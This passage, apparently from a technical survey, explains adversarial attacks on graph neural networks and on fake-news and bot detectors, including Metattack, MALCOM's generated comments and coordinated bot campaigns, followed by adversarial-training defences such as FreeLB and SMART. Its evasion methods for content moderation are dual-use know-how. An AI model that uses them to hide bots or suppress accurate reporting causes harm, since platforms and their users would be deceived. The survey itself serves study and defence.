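| Metattack | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

The third row uses the gradient at the end of training and leaves out the second part of the formula. It had almost no effect, so Metattack's success came from accounting for how the model would learn. In another experiment that supports this, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of Cora-ML's links. A model trained on the original network was still 83% accurate on the poisoned one, down from 85%. A model trained on the poisoned network was only 52% accurate, even on the original. A platform that kept its old weights would therefore lose little accuracy from such an attack until it retrained.

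On CiteSeer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that uses only each paper's words. The links had helped the model before the attack, but now they reduced its accuracy. Using features alone would avoid this problem on CiteSeer but not on PolBlogs, which has no node features.

On Cora-ML, about 80% of Metattack's changes added links, mostly between nodes of different classes. Linking different classes cannot fully explain the damage, because the random attack also did this and caused far less harm. Zügner and Günnemann did not establish what made Metattack's links so destructive.

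Metattack was less effective when the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes. With 10% of the links changed, the GCN's error on Cora-ML still rose to 21.2%, but on CiteSeer it went from 28.5% to 28.7%, well within the margin of error. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) extends this approach, using meta-gradients to attack models that predict which nodes will form links.

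### PGD with fractions of a link

Nettack and Metattack choose which links to add or remove one at a time, so they may miss more effective combinations. PGD adjusts all the inputs at once, but it needs values that can change gradually. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) meets this requirement by temporarily letting each link take any value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

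The attack gives each pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it. These numbers may not add up to more than the budget. After each gradient step, the attack brings the numbers back within the limits by raising any below 0 to 0 and lowering any above 1 to 1. If the total would still be too high, it subtracts the same amount from every number before clipping them this way, choosing the amount so that the clipped numbers add up to the budget.

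Finally, the attacker has to turn each s into a decision to flip that pair or leave it alone. Xu and colleagues treated each s as the probability of flipping the pair, drew many random sets of flips, and kept the set within the budget that harmed the model most. These probabilities keep the number of flips within the budget only on average, so the attacker has to discard the draws that exceed it.

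Rounding can weaken the attack. Take two accounts from the averaging example, each with one neighbour that scores 0.9, and a budget of three links to accounts that score 0.1. If links can be fractional, each account gets one and a half, which lowers both averages to (0.9 + 0.15) / 2.5 = 0.42. With whole links, each account needs two, so flipping both would take four. Three links flip one account and leave the other at exactly 0.5, so the attack causes one error instead of two.

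In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) identify this loss, called the relaxation gap, as one of the method's two main drawbacks. The other is scale, because the method needs a number for every pair of nodes. Cora-ML has nearly 4 million pairs, and a platform with a million accounts would have about 500 billion.

Even so, converting fractional links back to whole ones is easier than converting a shifted word vector to a real word, because each pair of nodes has only two possible states and a value between them can be read as a probability. A point between the vectors for "idiot" and "fool" can't be read that way. Xu and colleagues reported that their attack outperformed earlier ones limited to the same number of link changes.

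They also designed a version for poisoning, which alternates between changing the links and retraining the model. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that this was weaker than computing the changes against a fixed model and then training on the result. They often got stronger attacks than Metattack by using its meta-gradient in PGD instead of flipping one link at a time. The two methods work well together because the meta-gradient accounts for training and PGD avoids committing to each flip too early.

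### How many links an attacker may change

An attacker limited to changing 5% of a network's links can still change far more links than a typical node has. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that on Cora-ML this limit allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links. The figure of 798 seems to count every link twice, once from each end, since 5% of 7,981 links is 399. But 399 is still about 70 times the average node's number of links.

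If the only limit is a global budget, which caps the number of changes across the whole network, an attacker could use all 399 changes on a single paper. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible would do better to target the nodes that take the fewest new links to flip. In the averaging example, a node with six neighbours takes seven new links to flip, so 399 links would flip 57 such nodes. A node with one neighbour takes two, so 399 links would flip 199 of those.

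After such an attack, two-thirds of each target's links are new. If an account has become part of a different community, the classifier may be right to change its label, and the altered network is no longer an adversarial example. Dai and colleagues had the same concern about much smaller changes. In their tests, deleting two links instead of one could reduce accuracy to 60% or less, but they considered two deletions too large a change for nodes with so few links.

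A limit on changes to each node's links, called a local budget, prevents this kind of rewiring. It makes sense to set the limit in proportion to the node's number of links, because the number of changes needed to outweigh its neighbours grows in proportion too. The size of the limit still matters a lot. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked single nodes, they allowed changes equal to 100% of the target's links, which is exactly enough to produce a tie in the averaging example.

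Local budgets alone are not enough either. If each node in Cora-ML were allowed two changes, an attacker could add or remove up to 2,810 links, equal to 35% of the number already in the network. A realistic test of an attack on many nodes therefore needs both kinds of budget. Gosch and colleagues say that no earlier attack of this kind could stay within both, and they designed one that does, LR-BCD.

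The number of changes also doesn't show whether a real attacker could make them. Metattack and PGD can add a link between any two nodes, including two accounts the attacker doesn't control. Nettack is more realistic because every change must involve an attacker node, but the attacker needs to control only one end of a new link. That is realistic on networks where anyone can follow anyone, but less realistic where the other person has to accept a friend request.

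## Fake-news and bot detectors attacked through controlled accounts

An attacker who runs fake accounts can act only through them, by commenting, sharing or following, and has no access to the detector's parameters. Adding links is easier than deleting them, because a platform may keep a record of a share after the account removes it.

Adding comments or shares from controlled accounts cannot change whether a story is true, although rewording its text might. A detector that responds to these additions by switching a false story's label to "real" has therefore made an error.

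### Comments on someone else's article

Some fake-news detectors use the comments under an article as well as its text. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) exploits this by generating comments that change the detector's decision. Any account can comment, so the attacker does not need to own the article. Readers also tolerate slang and clumsy sentences more in comments than in news stories.

The attack trains a generator, a neural network that takes an article and produces a comment one word at a time. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

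loss = imitation + style + topic + attack

The imitation loss falls as the generator gets better at predicting real comments. The style loss comes from a second network trained to distinguish generated comments from human ones, while the generator is trained to produce comments that this network misclassifies as human. The topic loss keeps the comments close to the subjects of the headlines. The attack loss is a surrogate detector's loss for the label that the attacker wants. Choosing a word is not differentiable, so training uses a smooth approximation of each choice to compute gradients.

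The gradients adjust the generator's weights, which can change by tiny amounts just as pixels can. The generator still produces real words, so the attacker never has to round a shifted vector to the nearest word. Once trained, the generator can produce a comment for a new article without gradients or queries.

Le and colleagues trained the generator against one recurrent network, then tested the generated comments in a black-box attack on five detectors. The articles came from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, and Pheme, a collection of rumours about breaking events. The table shows how often, on average, the five detectors labelled an article as real.

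| Comment added | GossipCop | Pheme |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without an attack | 54% | 54% |
| Human comment copied from a related real article | 72% | 75% |
| Copied comment altered by HotFlip | 82% | 82% |
| MALCOM | 92% | 86% |

The high baseline of 54% suggests that these rates include articles that really were true, so the gain over that baseline is more informative than the reported rate of roughly 90%. An attacker could get about half of that gain without machine learning, by copying someone else's comment.

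The conditions also favoured the attacker. The target articles had no other comments, and the surrogate and the real detectors shared the same training data. The detectors were fairly weak even before the attack, with a best F-score of only 0.76 on GossipCop and 0.78 on Pheme. In a further white-box test on articles with up to 20 existing comments, MALCOM still succeeded at least 80% of the time if the attacker added two comments for every five already there, or eight on an article with 20.

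Filtering the comments helped against some attacks. Le and colleagues removed comments that had more than one suspicious spelling or strayed from the article's topic. The success of HotFlip and of TextBugger, an attack that misspells or replaces words, fell by about two thirds, while MALCOM remained the most successful. But the spelling check also removed about a third of the real comments. A classifier trained to spot MALCOM's comments would have caught around 70% of them, but it would also have removed 30% of human ones.

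Crowd workers recognised a generated comment as machine-written 61% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. But with only 46 responses, the test could easily have missed a real ability to recognise generated comments.

The same method can make a detector label a true story as fake. In one example, the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" did this to a genuine *Guardian* article. In white-box tests, such attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on Pheme. If a platform removes or hides stories that its detector flags, an attacker could use comments to suppress accurate reporting.

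### Sharing real news to protect a false story

Other detectors use the accounts that share a story. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) attacks GNNs that classify news posts in a graph linking users to the posts they have shared. Each post's features are an embedding of its text, and each user's are an embedding of their past posts.

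In a direct attack, an account with a respectable history shares the false story. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the false story then shares other posts. Wang and colleagues focused on indirect attacks because they expected real attackers to prefer them as a way to avoid detection.

To see how an indirect attack works, suppose a detector gives each account the average score of the posts it has shared, and then gives each story the average score of its sharers. Three accounts have shared a false story with a score of 0.9 and nothing else, so the story's sharers also average 0.9. The attacker controls two of the accounts and makes each share five real stories with scores of 0.1. The score of each controlled account falls to

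(0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.233

and the story's new average is

(0.9 + 2 × 0.233) / 3 = 0.46

If the threshold for "fake" is 0.5, the story now passes as real, although neither its text nor its list of sharers has changed.

Wang and colleagues modelled a campaign with three types of controlled account, each managed by its own agent (a program that learns which links to add). They took the accounts from users already in the data.

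| Type of account | How they chose it | Accounts, Politifact | Accounts, Gossipcop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | One earlier share | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborg, run partly by software | More than 10 earlier shares | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Crowd worker, paid to take part | More than 20 earlier shares, all of real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

Politifact and Gossipcop are networks of Twitter users and news posts, named after the fact-checking sites that supplied the labels. If every controlled account uses its full budget, the attack adds 350 shares on Politifact, about 0.03% of the links already in that network, and 3,000 on Gossipcop, about 0.1%.

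The attacker has grey-box access and trains a surrogate of the same kind of GNN as the detector. The method reuses code from RL-S2V and the same rewards, 1 if the surrogate mislabels the target post and −1 if it does not, but the three agents share each reward so that they work together. Each agent learns a function Q that estimates the long-term value of adding a particular link a when the network is in state s:

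Q(s, a) = R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward, s′ is the network after the change, and a′ is any link the agent could add next. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At each step, each of the three agents proposes the link with the highest estimated value, and a central controller combines their proposals in fixed proportions.

The next table shows the share of targeted fake stories that each detector labelled as real after an indirect attack. GAT (graph attention network) weights a node's neighbours by learned importance. GraphSAGE summarises the neighbours separately, then combines that summary with the node's own vector.

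| Attack | Politifact: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Gossipcop: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links from the same accounts | 45% | 14% | 13% | 28% | 6% | 25% |
| Bots only | 82% | 17% | 16% | 45% | 14% | 23% |
| Cyborgs only | 91% | 15% | 18% | 52% | 18% | 32% |
| Crowd workers only | 86% | 8% | 13% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| All three agents | 92% | 33% | 28% | 64% | 21% | 36% |

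The attack was highly effective against the GCN on Politifact, but random links achieved nearly half that success rate. Under attack, the other two detectors still labelled roughly two thirds or more of the fake stories as fake. Wang and colleagues link the GCN's weakness to its use of a weighted average, which a few extreme neighbours can shift a long way.

Cyborgs alone did almost as well as all three agents together against the GCN on Politifact. Coordination seems to have mattered more against GAT, where the combined attack nearly doubled the best single agent's rate. Some of that advantage may come from having more accounts.

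These rates include any targets that the detector had already mislabelled before the attack. Without an attack, the three detectors mislabelled 13% to 20% of Politifact posts, so the 13% and 14% in the table's first row may reflect ordinary errors rather than any effect of the random links. The Politifact test also had only 62 target posts, real and fake combined, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

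The percentage improvements that Wang and colleagues report are misleading because they were calculated in different ways. For GAT, they divided the gain on Politifact by the attack's own success rate, which gives 57.6%, but divided the gain on Gossipcop by the random baseline's success rate, which gives 250%. Dividing both by the baseline's rate narrows the gap to 136% and 250%, and in absolute terms the gain was larger on Politifact, at 19 percentage points compared with 15.

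### Why popular stories are harder to hide

If 100 accounts instead of three had shared the story in the averaging example, changing two would lower its score only to 0.89. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they attacked fake stories using 10 crowd workers on Politifact and 50 on Gossipcop.

| Times shared | Politifact: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Gossipcop: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
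|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 30% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 15% | 14% | 11% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| 100 or more | 6% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

The attack rarely worked on stories that had already spread widely. This benefits a platform that checks stories repeatedly, because each genuine share reduces the influence of the attacker's accounts. The benefit is smaller if the platform checks a story only once, soon after it appears, or if a mistaken early label allows the story to spread.

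The attack also succeeded more often when the detector was less confident. With GAT on Politifact, it succeeded on 33% of fake stories scored between 0.5 and 0.7, but on only 18% of the others. The main result for GAT is also 33%, so that result may cover only borderline stories rather than all fake ones.

Direct attacks were more successful than indirect ones against GAT, but less successful against GCN and GraphSAGE. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a platform uses would therefore not know which approach to choose. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms use several kinds of detector and monitor the other posts of users who share a story.

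In these tests, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every user, post and link, along with their features and labels, on the grounds that social-media data are public. But outsiders can see only what a platform lets them collect, and they would have to guess many of the labels. Limited knowledge could weaken an indirect attack considerably, as it did Nettack's influencer attacks.

### Bots that adjust their behaviour

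A bot detector classifies accounts instead of stories. The earliest attacks on bot detectors changed a bot's actions but not its links. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) represented each account's history as a string of letters, with T for a tweet, C for a reply and A for a retweet. The histories TTATC and CTTAA, for example, share the three-action run TTA. Accounts controlled by the same software may share much longer runs, and one existing detector looked for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar histories.

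Cresci and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve groups of bots. The algorithm randomly changed some actions, recombined sequences from different bots, and kept the groups whose pattern of shared runs of actions was closest to that of a group of human accounts. Because the measure compares whole groups, the bots could not succeed by all copying the same convincing human. The evolved bots escaped current detection techniques, though the experiment changed only their sequences of actions, not their text or connections.

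Looking human is only part of a bot operator's aim, since a bot that never posts anything suspicious may also be useless. Le, who had led the work on MALCOM, took this into account in a later attack. Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021), in *Socialbots on Fire*, trained two agents to run a bot together. One decides whether to tweet, retweet, reply or mention someone, and the other chooses which user to approach as a possible follower. Their shared objective is

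reach × (1 + T)

where reach is the number of people that a message from the bot's followers would influence in a simulation, and T is the time step at which the detector catches the bot. A bot with a reach of 500 that lasts 20 steps scores 10,500. One with a reach of only 300 scores 18,300 if it lasts 60 steps, so growing too aggressively can be a poor strategy.

The black-box detector was trained on nearly 15,000 Twitter accounts and had an F-score of about 0.9. It checked the bot at regular intervals, using ten statistics such as the average number of tweets per time step and the ratio of replies to tweets. Compared with simpler strategies, the trained bots gained up to 18% more influence and were up to 40% better at avoiding detection. Le and colleagues trained the bots on artificial networks and tested them on real ones, but they simulated how messages spread and how hard it was to win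 a follower. The detector also ignored the text of posts and the network around the account.

### One new account and one new link

Graph-based bot detectors use the network around an account, which attackers can also manipulate. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the fake-news attack, tried to hide a bot by adding a single account and a single link. The attack succeeded only if the detector labelled both the target bot and the new account as human. Without the second requirement, an attacker could protect one bot by exposing another.

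The attack works in four steps:

1. Train a surrogate GNN on the public data. It encodes an account's description, tweets, numerical properties and categories separately, then combines them with information from the accounts it is connected to.
2. Generate an embedding for the new account from the embeddings of the target and its neighbours, together with the surrogate's learned weights.
3. Choose whether the new account should follow the target or one of the target's direct neighbours.
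4. Convert the new account's embedding into a profile that someone could create.

Training for the second and third steps lowers the probability the surrogate assigns to the target being a bot and raises the probability it assigns to the target being human. The attacker then relies on the attack transferring from the surrogate to the real detector.

Wang, Qiao and colleagues tested the attack on four GNN designs, using the Twitter datasets Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22. Cresci-2015 contains 5,301 accounts. TwiBot-22 contains about a million, but because of memory limits they used five parts of it with about 50,000 accounts each.

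| Detector | Cresci-2015: target labelled human | New account caught | TwiBot-22: target labelled human | New account caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 2.7% |
| HGT | 94.8% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 5.4% |
| Simple-HGN | 95.7% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 7.4% |
| R-GCN | 95.7% | 0.1% | 73.7% | 12.9% |

HGT, Simple-HGN and R-GCN are GNNs that distinguish between kinds of link. The rate at which R-GCN caught the new account on TwiBot-22 had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across repetitions.

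Training the attack on one part of TwiBot-22 and using it on the others hardly changed the success rates. The choice of surrogate mattered more. With a GCN as the surrogate, the detectors caught 67% to 80% of the new accounts on TwiBot-22, although the attack hid the target bots about as often as before from every detector except the GCN.

It is harder to tell how much the attack itself achieved. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector labels the target bot as human afterwards, but they do not report how many of these bots the detectors had already missed. Against R-GCN on TwiBot-22, the full method had a success rate of 73.7%. The rate was 74.9% when the new account copied the target's own embedding, and 74.4% when the new account was connected to a randomly chosen nearby node. Since neither designing the account nor choosing its link carefully raised the success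 rate in this test, the detector may have been missing many of these bots before the attack.

Designing the account did help it avoid detection itself. On TwiBot-22, the detectors caught it 3% to 13% of the time, compared with 27% to 39% when it was a copy of the target.

### From an embedding back to a profile

An attack on embeddings is useful only if the attacker can create an account that has the desired embedding. For numerical properties, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to reverse the surrogate's encoding. If x is the embedding of an account's numbers, n the true numbers and n̂ the network's reconstruction, the training loss is

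|n̂ − n| + 0.01 · |encode(n̂) − x|

The first part requires the recovered numbers to match the real ones. The second encodes the recovered numbers again and checks that the result is close to the original embedding. Another network recovers categories, such as whether the account is verified.

Rounding a large count to a whole number changes it very little, whereas a shifted word vector rarely has a real word that close to it. Accounts in TwiBot-22 follow 2,251 others on average, with a standard deviation of 15,782. If the network's target value is 0.1 standard deviations above the average, the new account would need to follow 3,829.2 others. Rounding this to 3,829 changes the standardised value by about 0.00001.

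Realistic limits on an account matter more than rounding. Wang and colleagues capped the number of accounts followed at 5,000, so a requested value of 10,142, which is 0.5 standard deviations above the average, would fall to 5,000, or 0.17 standard deviations above. They also set the number of followers to zero, because the attacker would otherwise have to attract or buy them, and limited the account's age to 100 active days.

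Even within these limits, the profile may not be believable, because numbers that may be possible separately can look absurd together to a human moderator. On TwiBot-22 the new account could have up to 40,000 posts, so an account at both limits would have posted 400 times a day for 100 days without gaining a follower.

The method also leaves out the text, because recovering words from an embedding was too difficult. Wang and colleagues set the values for the description and tweets to zero, so the detectors classified an account with thousands of posts but no words in them. An attacker would have to write those posts, and their embeddings could change the classification. The conversion works well for counts, which are nearly continuous, but does not handle text, which is discrete.

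### Two hundred accounts working together

*ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in an attack on graph-based bot detectors. The attacker controls 100 simple automated bots, 50 cyborgs and 50 "evolving" bots that imitate real users. Three agents choose which target accounts the bots connect to, with the same rewards of 1 and −1 used in the fake-news attack. The attacker does not know the detector's architecture, so uses a GCN as a surrogate. The attacker can see the network, all accounts' data and some of the labels.

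A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, creates the evolving bots. It starts with a real user's features x₀ and adds random noise ε:

xₜ = √ā · x₀ + √(1 − ā) · ε

With ā = 0.9, for example, the model keeps about 95% of each original value and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. It then removes the noise step by step, which produces a slightly different user. Yang and colleagues compare this to stealing someone's profile and making small changes. However, they add the resulting features directly to the graph without converting them into a profile, so this part of the attack is less practical than the single-account method.

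The table shows detection accuracy before and after the attack. AirGNN, APPNP and SGC are other GNN designs. The last row shows the accuracy of a trivial detector that gives every labelled account the dataset's more common label.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB-Large | Cresci-15 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.1% → 71.9% | 83.3% → 70.8% | 91.8% → 63.2% | 78.5% → 76.1% |
| GAT | 85.5% → 54.1% | 83.4% → 72.2% | 92.0% → 48.2% | 73.0% → 72.2% |
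| GraphSAGE | 85.4% → 84.0% | 86.5% → 84.6% | 95.1% → 56.6% | 85.7% → 83.4% |
| AirGNN | 72.7% → 55.3% | 81.9% → 72.1% | 94.4% → 45.2% | 72.4% → 72.2% |
| APPNP | 76.2% → 65.1% | 84.0% → 72.2% | 94.6% → 49.3% | 83.7% → 77.1% |
| SGC | 78.4% → 69.1% | 81.8% → 72.0% | 92.0% → 53.3% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| Always the more common label | 55.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% | 73.1% |

On MGTAB-Large, the attack lowered the accuracy of five of the six detectors by 10 to 12 points. If the test accounts had the same mix of bots and humans as the full dataset, this left the five detectors slightly less accurate than labelling every account human, which removed all the benefit of using them.

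Yang and colleagues attribute the small drops on MGTAB to the network's 1.7 million links, of which the attacker's additions make up only 0.35%. But GAT and AirGNN were only about as accurate as the trivial detector before the attack, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and their results do not show that they resisted the attack.

GraphSAGE resisted the attack well on the two large networks. Yang and colleagues explain that it considers only a sample of each node's neighbours, which often leaves out the few malicious links. Sampling did not protect it on Cresci-15, where accounts have few links and the attack increased the total number of links by 15%.

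The choice of links mattered on TwiBot-20. Random links reduced GAT's accuracy only from 85.5% to 85.4%, while RoBCtrl reduced it to 54.1%. Automated bots alone reduced it to 59.5%, adding cyborgs brought it to 54.4%, and adding evolving bots lowered it by another 0.3 points. On Cresci-15, adding evolving bots reduced the GCN's accuracy from 73.1% to 63.2%, but GraphSAGE and AirGNN were slightly more accurate when the attack included evolving bots.

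These figures come from a single random seed, and a second experiment by Yang and colleagues gave very different ones. In the second experiment, GAT's accuracy on Cresci-15 fell to 78.4%, compared with 48.2% in the first, and APPNP's accuracy on MGTAB fell to 52.2%, compared with 77.1%. The attack was effective in both experiments, but the size of the drop for any one detector is unreliable.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. A bot operator wants bots to pass as human, but the agents earned the same reward for making the detector label a human as a bot. An attacker might want that too, for example to get opponents' accounts suspended, but the figures do not show how often each happened.

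Yang and colleagues looked for visible traces of the attack in the network. The distribution of links per account changed only slightly, but other measures changed more. On Cresci-15, the largest connected group grew from 1,275 accounts to about 1,778 because the bots connected parts of the network that had been separate. Links between bots and real users also became noticeably more common. The researchers suggest that platforms look for coordinated groups rather than judge each account alone, but they did not test this or any other defence.

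### What the laboratory networks leave out

None of these experiments attacked a detector that a platform uses. The researchers trained their target detectors on public data, and platforms keep their own detectors secret. Le and colleagues came closest in one respect, because many of the statistics in their detector also appear in Botometer, a widely used public tool for scoring Twitter accounts. A platform may also have information that public datasets lack, such as which accounts log in from the same device, and this could expose two accounts even if their profiles are convincing and their links well chosen.

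The experiments also did not test accounts run by language models, though the most recent dates from 2025. MALCOM's generator is a small network trained to write short comments, the single-account attack produces no text, and RoBCtrl creates sets of features. A language model could write the missing posts and hold conversations, and it might persuade real people to follow the account. The attacks described here cannot create those follower links because their agents control only one end of a connection. But hundreds of accounts using the same model might resemble one another in ways a detector could learn. Tests on these datasets cannot show which effect would be stronger.

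Most of the tests also use a frozen copy of a network, in which nobody reports or unfollows a suspicious account and the platform doesn't suspend it halfway through the attack. The attack in *Socialbots on Fire* is an exception, because being caught ends the bot's run. In the fake-news attack, the "crowd workers" were ordinary users with long records of sharing real news, whom the researchers treated as being under the attacker's control. A real attacker would have to recruit such people, buy their accounts or spend months building similar histories. The budgets of 100, 50 and 20 accounts reflect the idea that trusted accounts cost more, but they are not based on actual prices.

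Datasets also differ in their share of bots, which is 63% in Cresci-2015 but 14% in TwiBot-22, so a detector's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other. If bots are rare, even a small error rate on humans produces many false alarms. The platform may then have to require stronger evidence before it acts, which makes evasion easier.

The labels also have limits, because any bot that fooled the annotators is labelled as human. A detector trained on these labels learns to accept such bots, and accepting them counts as correct when the detector is tested against the same labels.

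## Adversarial training on word and node embeddings

A platform controls its classifier's embeddings, so it can add a small vector to the one for "idiot" and train on the result. An attacker can't make such a small change to a posted word. Researchers first used this kind of training to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, and only later tested whether it also helped against word-replacement attacks.

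### Moving a word's vector

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought adversarial training from images to text. For each training text, they joined the embeddings of all its words into one long vector s and added the perturbation

r = −ε · g / |g|, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s, θ)

Here p is the probability the model gives the correct label y, and g is the direction in which the logarithm of p rises fastest. The minus sign reverses that direction, and dividing by the length of g makes r exactly ε long. FGSM changes every input value by the same amount, whereas this formula changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so the words that matter most to the prediction change the most.

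In the earlier example, "Please ignore this idiot", the gradient of the loss for "idiot" was (−0.5, 0.2), with length 0.54. Suppose the gradients for the other three words are zero. With ε = 0.3, the perturbation is (−0.28, 0.11), and "idiot" moves from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.72, 1.11). The filter then trains on both versions of the post, both labelled "toxic".

Training could make this method less effective by enlarging the embeddings. If every number in the embeddings doubled and the weights that multiply them halved, the predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of length 0.3 would have only half the effect. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings. They subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training data.

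Miyato and colleagues intended the method for regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They said they did not intend it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

### Training without labels

The formula above requires the correct label, but a platform has far more posts than its moderators can label. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and others had developed earlier, works without labels by requiring only that a small perturbation leave the prediction unchanged. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same:

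KL( p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) )

If a perturbation lowers a filter's confidence that a comment is toxic from 90% to 70%, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. Training reduces this divergence whether or not the comment is toxic.

The divergence is at its minimum when there is no perturbation, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to find the worst perturbation. Miyato and colleagues therefore first added a tiny random vector to the embeddings, then computed the gradient at that point and scaled it to length ε.

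They tested both methods on IMDB film reviews, using 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training. The classifier was a recurrent network that was first trained to predict the next word.

| Training method | Reviews perturbed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | None | 7.39% |
| Random noise | Labelled | 7.20% |
| Random noise | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | Labelled | 6.21% |
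| Virtual adversarial | Labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |
| Both adversarial methods | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.09% |

The best result matched the state of the art at the time. Random noise on all the reviews gave about 40% of the improvement, so some of the benefit came from having more text and some from choosing the direction of the perturbation.

Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. Without it, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", a problem that TextFooler avoids by using specially adjusted embeddings. "Bad" fell to 19th after adversarial training and to 21st after virtual adversarial training. Training moved the two words apart because a small perturbation could otherwise have turned praise into criticism.

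The virtual method also reduced errors on product reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. On short review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, however, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1% when used alone, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. The training data included only 9,596 labelled snippets but nearly 8 million unlabelled texts from Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled texts had dominated training, so that it put more weight on stable predictions than on correct ones. A platform with many short posts and few labels could have the same problem.

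### FreeLB and SMART

Perturbing embeddings in several steps, as PGD does for images, is expensive for a large language model because each step requires a pass forwards and backwards through the network. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, made better use of those passes:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Run the model and compute two gradients in the same backward pass, one for the perturbation and one for the model's parameters.
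3. Use the first gradient to make the perturbation more harmful, and store the second.
4. After K such steps, update the parameters once, using the average of the stored gradients.

Standard PGD training updates the parameters using only the final perturbation. FreeLB trains on K perturbed versions of each text with almost the same amount of computation, which is still much more than ordinary training needs.

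Language models often train with dropout, which switches off a random set of units on each pass through the network. FreeLB keeps that set fixed for all K attack steps, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network. Keeping it fixed raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1% on RTE, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated FreeLB on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks that includes RTE. BERT's overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4, but RoBERTa's rose only from 88.5 to 88.8.

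Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, built on the virtual method instead. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

λ · average over texts of [ max over |x̃ − x| ≤ ε of D( f(x̃), f(x) ) ]

Here x is the embedding of a text, x̃ is a perturbed version of it, f gives the model's predicted probabilities, D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and λ is the weight of the penalty. SMART also discourages any single training update from changing the model's predictions much.

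Jiang and colleagues removed each component in turn to see how much it contributed. The table shows BERT's accuracy on RTE and on MNLI, a similar task with far more training data.

| Training method | MNLI, 393,000 examples | RTE, 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without perturbations | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| SMART without the limit on updates | 85.4% | 71.2% |

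On RTE, either component alone achieved nearly all of the gain. With so few examples, overfitting was probably the main problem, and there are several ways to reduce it. The perturbations mattered more on MNLI, where using them alone gave 0.9 of the 1.1 points gained.

Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on ANLI, a collection of inference questions that people had written to mislead earlier language models. When they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, SMART raised its test accuracy from 51.9% to 56.9%. But because the questions targeted earlier models, this does not show how well a model trained with SMART would resist someone searching for that model's weaknesses.

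### Perturbing the features of nodes

A GNN also takes lists of numbers as input, namely each node's features. In *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), Deng, Dong and Zhu applied virtual adversarial training to these features and found it less effective than it should have been.

Adversarial training on several nodes at once can fail to use the worst perturbation within the budget, because nodes share neighbours. Suppose two accounts follow the same third account, and the worst perturbation for each would change the third account's feature by 0.1. If training processes both accounts together, the two changes add up to 0.2 when they point the same way, which exceeds the budget, and cancel out when they point in opposite directions.

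Deng and colleagues offered two solutions. One perturbs only a random sample of nodes that are too far apart to affect each other. In a two-layer network, the shortest path between any two nodes in the sample must contain at least four other nodes. The other solution computes the perturbations for all nodes jointly over ten steps, with a penalty on their total size. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on three citation networks and on Nell, a network of facts.

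| Training method | Cora | CiteSeer | Pubmed | Nell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 66.0% |
| Random perturbations | 82.3% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 65.9% |
| Plain virtual method | 82.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Separated nodes | 83.4% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
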